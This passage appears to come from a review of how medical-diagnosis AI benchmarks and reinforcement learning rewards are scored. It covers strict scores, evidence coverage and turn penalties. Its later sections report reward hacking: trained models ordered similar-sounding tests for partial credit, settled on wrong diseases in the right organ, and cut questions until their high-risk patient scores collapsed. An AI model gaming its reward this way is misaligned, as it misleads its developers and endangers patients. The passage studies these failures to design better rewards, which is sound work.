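As with accuracy and evidence quality in ROUNDS-Bench, separate averages do not show whether the good results occurred in the same cases. KlinikeBench addresses this with a strict score, under which a case passes only if the model gives the right diagnosis, asks about every topic on the clinicians' list, and completes every required action within the case's constraints.

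Across 31 models, Fang and colleagues found an average diagnostic accuracy of 73.6% and an average strict score of 13.4%. The gap was wider for GPT-5.3-codex, which diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but had a strict score of only 3.6%, mainly because it seldom completed all the required actions.

An all-or-nothing score falls quickly as the number of requirements grows. The median KlinikeBench case has four required topics and five required actions. If a model met each of these nine requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine in 39% of cases. An all-or-nothing score also treats a model that missed one question the same as a model that asked none.

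It can hide changes between models as well. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same diagnostic accuracy and almost the same strict score:

| Model | Diagnosis right (%) | All required actions completed (%) | Required topics covered (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 49.8 | 84.4 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 24.3 |

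The newer Claude model completed the required actions more often but asked about fewer of the required topics. A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing had changed.

TeleMedBench, the set of simulated online consultations, also requires a model to pass all three parts of a case (clinical decisions, use of tools and quality of the consultation), so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to when it stopped. Zhu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the best score for clinical decisions, at about 43%, but an overall score below 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, at 23.4%, without leading on clinical decisions.

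Neither benchmark's strict score measures delay, so a model can pass a KlinikeBench case after asking many unnecessary questions. Allowing more questions may even raise the score. On 50 KlinikeBench cases, removing the step limit raised the strict score from 28% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra, from 34% to 38% for Claude Opus 5 and from 20% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 5. This evidence is weak, because each gain is only two to four cases and the scores did not rise steadily as the limit increased, but it is still a reason to report results at more than one limit.

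A single score is hard to avoid when a tester publishes a ranking or a developer trains a model. It is much more informative when reported with the separate figures for accuracy and stopping, and with the penalty per turn at which the ranking changes. In the invented example, the report would state that Model C overtakes Model B when the penalty is below 0.029 per turn.

### Adding coverage of the relevant evidence

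A further measure is the share of the relevant evidence that the model uncovered. In January 2026, Long and colleagues defined this as the information coverage rate in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*:

coverage = relevant facts the model uncovered / all relevant facts in the case

GPT-5-mini divided 1,000 cases from five collections into single facts, such as one symptom or one test result. The simulated patient can reveal at most two facts per answer, and a separate program returns test results. Because every reply draws on numbered facts, the tester can calculate coverage without judging the quality of the questions.

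Ten models were, on average, about 20 percentage points less accurate when they had to gather the evidence than when they had the whole record. Models with higher coverage were generally more accurate, but the GPT-5 models were better at interpreting evidence and the Qwen2.5 models at gathering it.

Long and colleagues then combined the two strengths in a system that checks whether the evidence supports a proposed diagnosis and asks for more if it does not. When the small Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the rest, the system averaged 63.9% coverage and got 58.2% of diagnoses right. With GPT-5-mini in every role, it averaged 56.4% coverage and got 51.5% right. When GPT-5-mini asked the questions and Qwen2.5-7B did the rest, it got only 27.1% right. Coverage therefore measures a skill at asking questions that accuracy alone can obscure.

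Coverage is a poor measure of when to stop, however, because it counts every fact equally. In the case of the woman with the bleeding throat, a model that asked about her whole history but skipped the biopsy could have higher coverage than one that ordered the biopsy early and established the diagnosis. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, and that experts may disagree about which facts are necessary.

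The turn limit also restricts coverage. In the collection based on hospital records, the average patient has almost 22 facts, not counting test results. At two facts per answer, a model would need about 11 of its 16 turns to obtain them, leaving five for tests. Low coverage in such a case may be due more to the limit than to a decision to stop.

Long and colleagues' own test of different limits suggests that full coverage is the wrong target. With Qwen2.5-72B on difficult journal cases, accuracy and coverage both rose quickly over the first few turns and then levelled off, with coverage typically doing so slightly later. The last facts the model uncovered seem to have added little to its accuracy.

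Testers could make coverage more useful for judging stops by having clinicians mark the decisive facts in advance. KlinikeBench's list of required topics partly does this, but it gives credit for a topic only if the model asks about it, even when the patient has already volunteered the answer. That is reasonable for grading an interview, but a stop should be judged on the information the model had, whether or not it asked for it.

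### What happens when a score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the score.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a reward that subtracted 0.03 for each question. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. The model could ask about individual findings and then had to choose an action, such as routine evaluation or emergency treatment. Every action had a set value for each level of severity, so a program could calculate the best questioning strategy, which averages 3.9 questions.

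One version of the reward was the value of the action minus a penalty for questions. Another also rewarded each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. A third approach trained questioning and deciding separately. The last column adds the penalty back to the score to show only the quality of the decisions.

| Training | Questions per case | Score after the charge | Score before the charge |
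|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.326 |
| Charge for questions | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.340 |
| Charge, plus payment for informative answers | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| Separate training for questions and decisions | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.454 |

Training with the charge alone raised the score by 0.034, but about 0.020 of that gain came from asking fewer questions. The model already asked too few questions before training, and afterward it asked even fewer.

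Rewarding informative answers improved the decisions more, although the model still asked too little. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal score for 67% of moderately ill patients, compared with 38% under the penalty alone. Separate training produced the best decisions but too many questions, including for patients with nothing seriously wrong.

The test set included only two high-risk patients out of 60, so we can learn almost nothing from it about emergencies. A related experiment on medication refills included seven high-risk patients. In that experiment, a model that had first learned from good examples asked 2.8 questions per case before training with the charge and 1.3 after. Its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on the high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Seven patients are still very few, but a reward based on averages risks this kind of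 result.

The size of the reward for information also matters. In a third task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units. Each question carried a penalty of 0.03, so the reward for a useful one outweighed the penalty only if it was above about 0.09 per unit. The model asked 1.2 questions with a reward of 0.03 per unit, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2. The ideal number was about 2.8. Yet the model that asked 2.7 questions had a slightly lower overall score than the one that asked 1.2. A model can evidently learn to ask the right number of questions without learning which ones to ask or how to use the answers.

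In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward that did not penalize the number of turns. Their original system, from May 2026, learned by imitating 32,681 examples of diagnostic work. In a later extension, they also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a reward for the correct diagnosis and a smaller one for ordering tests that appear in the case report. A test earned credit only if the model's leading diagnosis did not move further from the truth after the result. The reward also slightly penalized ordering the same test under different names.

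On 100 difficult cases, the trained model was right 70% of the time, compared with 46% before training. The estimated cost of tests rose from about $841 to $1,011 per case. Consultations grew from 3.0 to 4.1 turns, so the reward did not work by shortening them. It is harder to say whether the reward improved stopping, because Hsu and colleagues did not compare when the model stopped with when it had enough evidence. The model was also told in its instructions that two to four tests are usually enough, which may have influenced how long it continued.

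Hsu and colleagues also describe how a model exploited partial credit for tests and diagnoses that resembled the right ones. It learned to order similar-sounding tests that answered a different question, or settled quickly on a wrong disease in the right organ. They also decided against rewarding only tests that improved the leading diagnosis, since a model could score higher by repeatedly changing that diagnosis than by stopping.

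Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, designed a reward specifically for timing. Their model listens to a conversation between patients and clinicians and repeatedly chooses whether to wait or name a diagnosis. It cannot ask questions. The reward contains several defences against gaming:

- A diagnosis during the opening stage, before the conversation has moved past the main complaint, brings a penalty even if it is right.
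- After that stage, a correct diagnosis earns less the later it comes, while a wrong one gains nothing by coming sooner.
- Never giving a diagnosis brings the largest penalty for delay. In the part of the reward for accuracy, it costs less than a wrong first diagnosis.
- The model also earns credit for staying right after its first diagnosis.

Ge and colleagues tested a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 60 simulated emergency calls and 69 history-taking conversations. Its first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of the calls and 51.2% of the conversations, both the highest among the trained methods they compared. The model also committed to a diagnosis early, so these results are better evidence of improved timing than fewer turns alone would be.

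The reward still depends on how Ge and colleagues define the right moment to stop, which is when another model starts to give the correct diagnosis reliably and continues to do so until the end of the conversation. A model may be able to predict the answer well before a physician would consider the alternatives excluded. One of their measures has the same limitation, because it counts a decision to commit as good whenever the diagnosis is right, even if it was a lucky guess.
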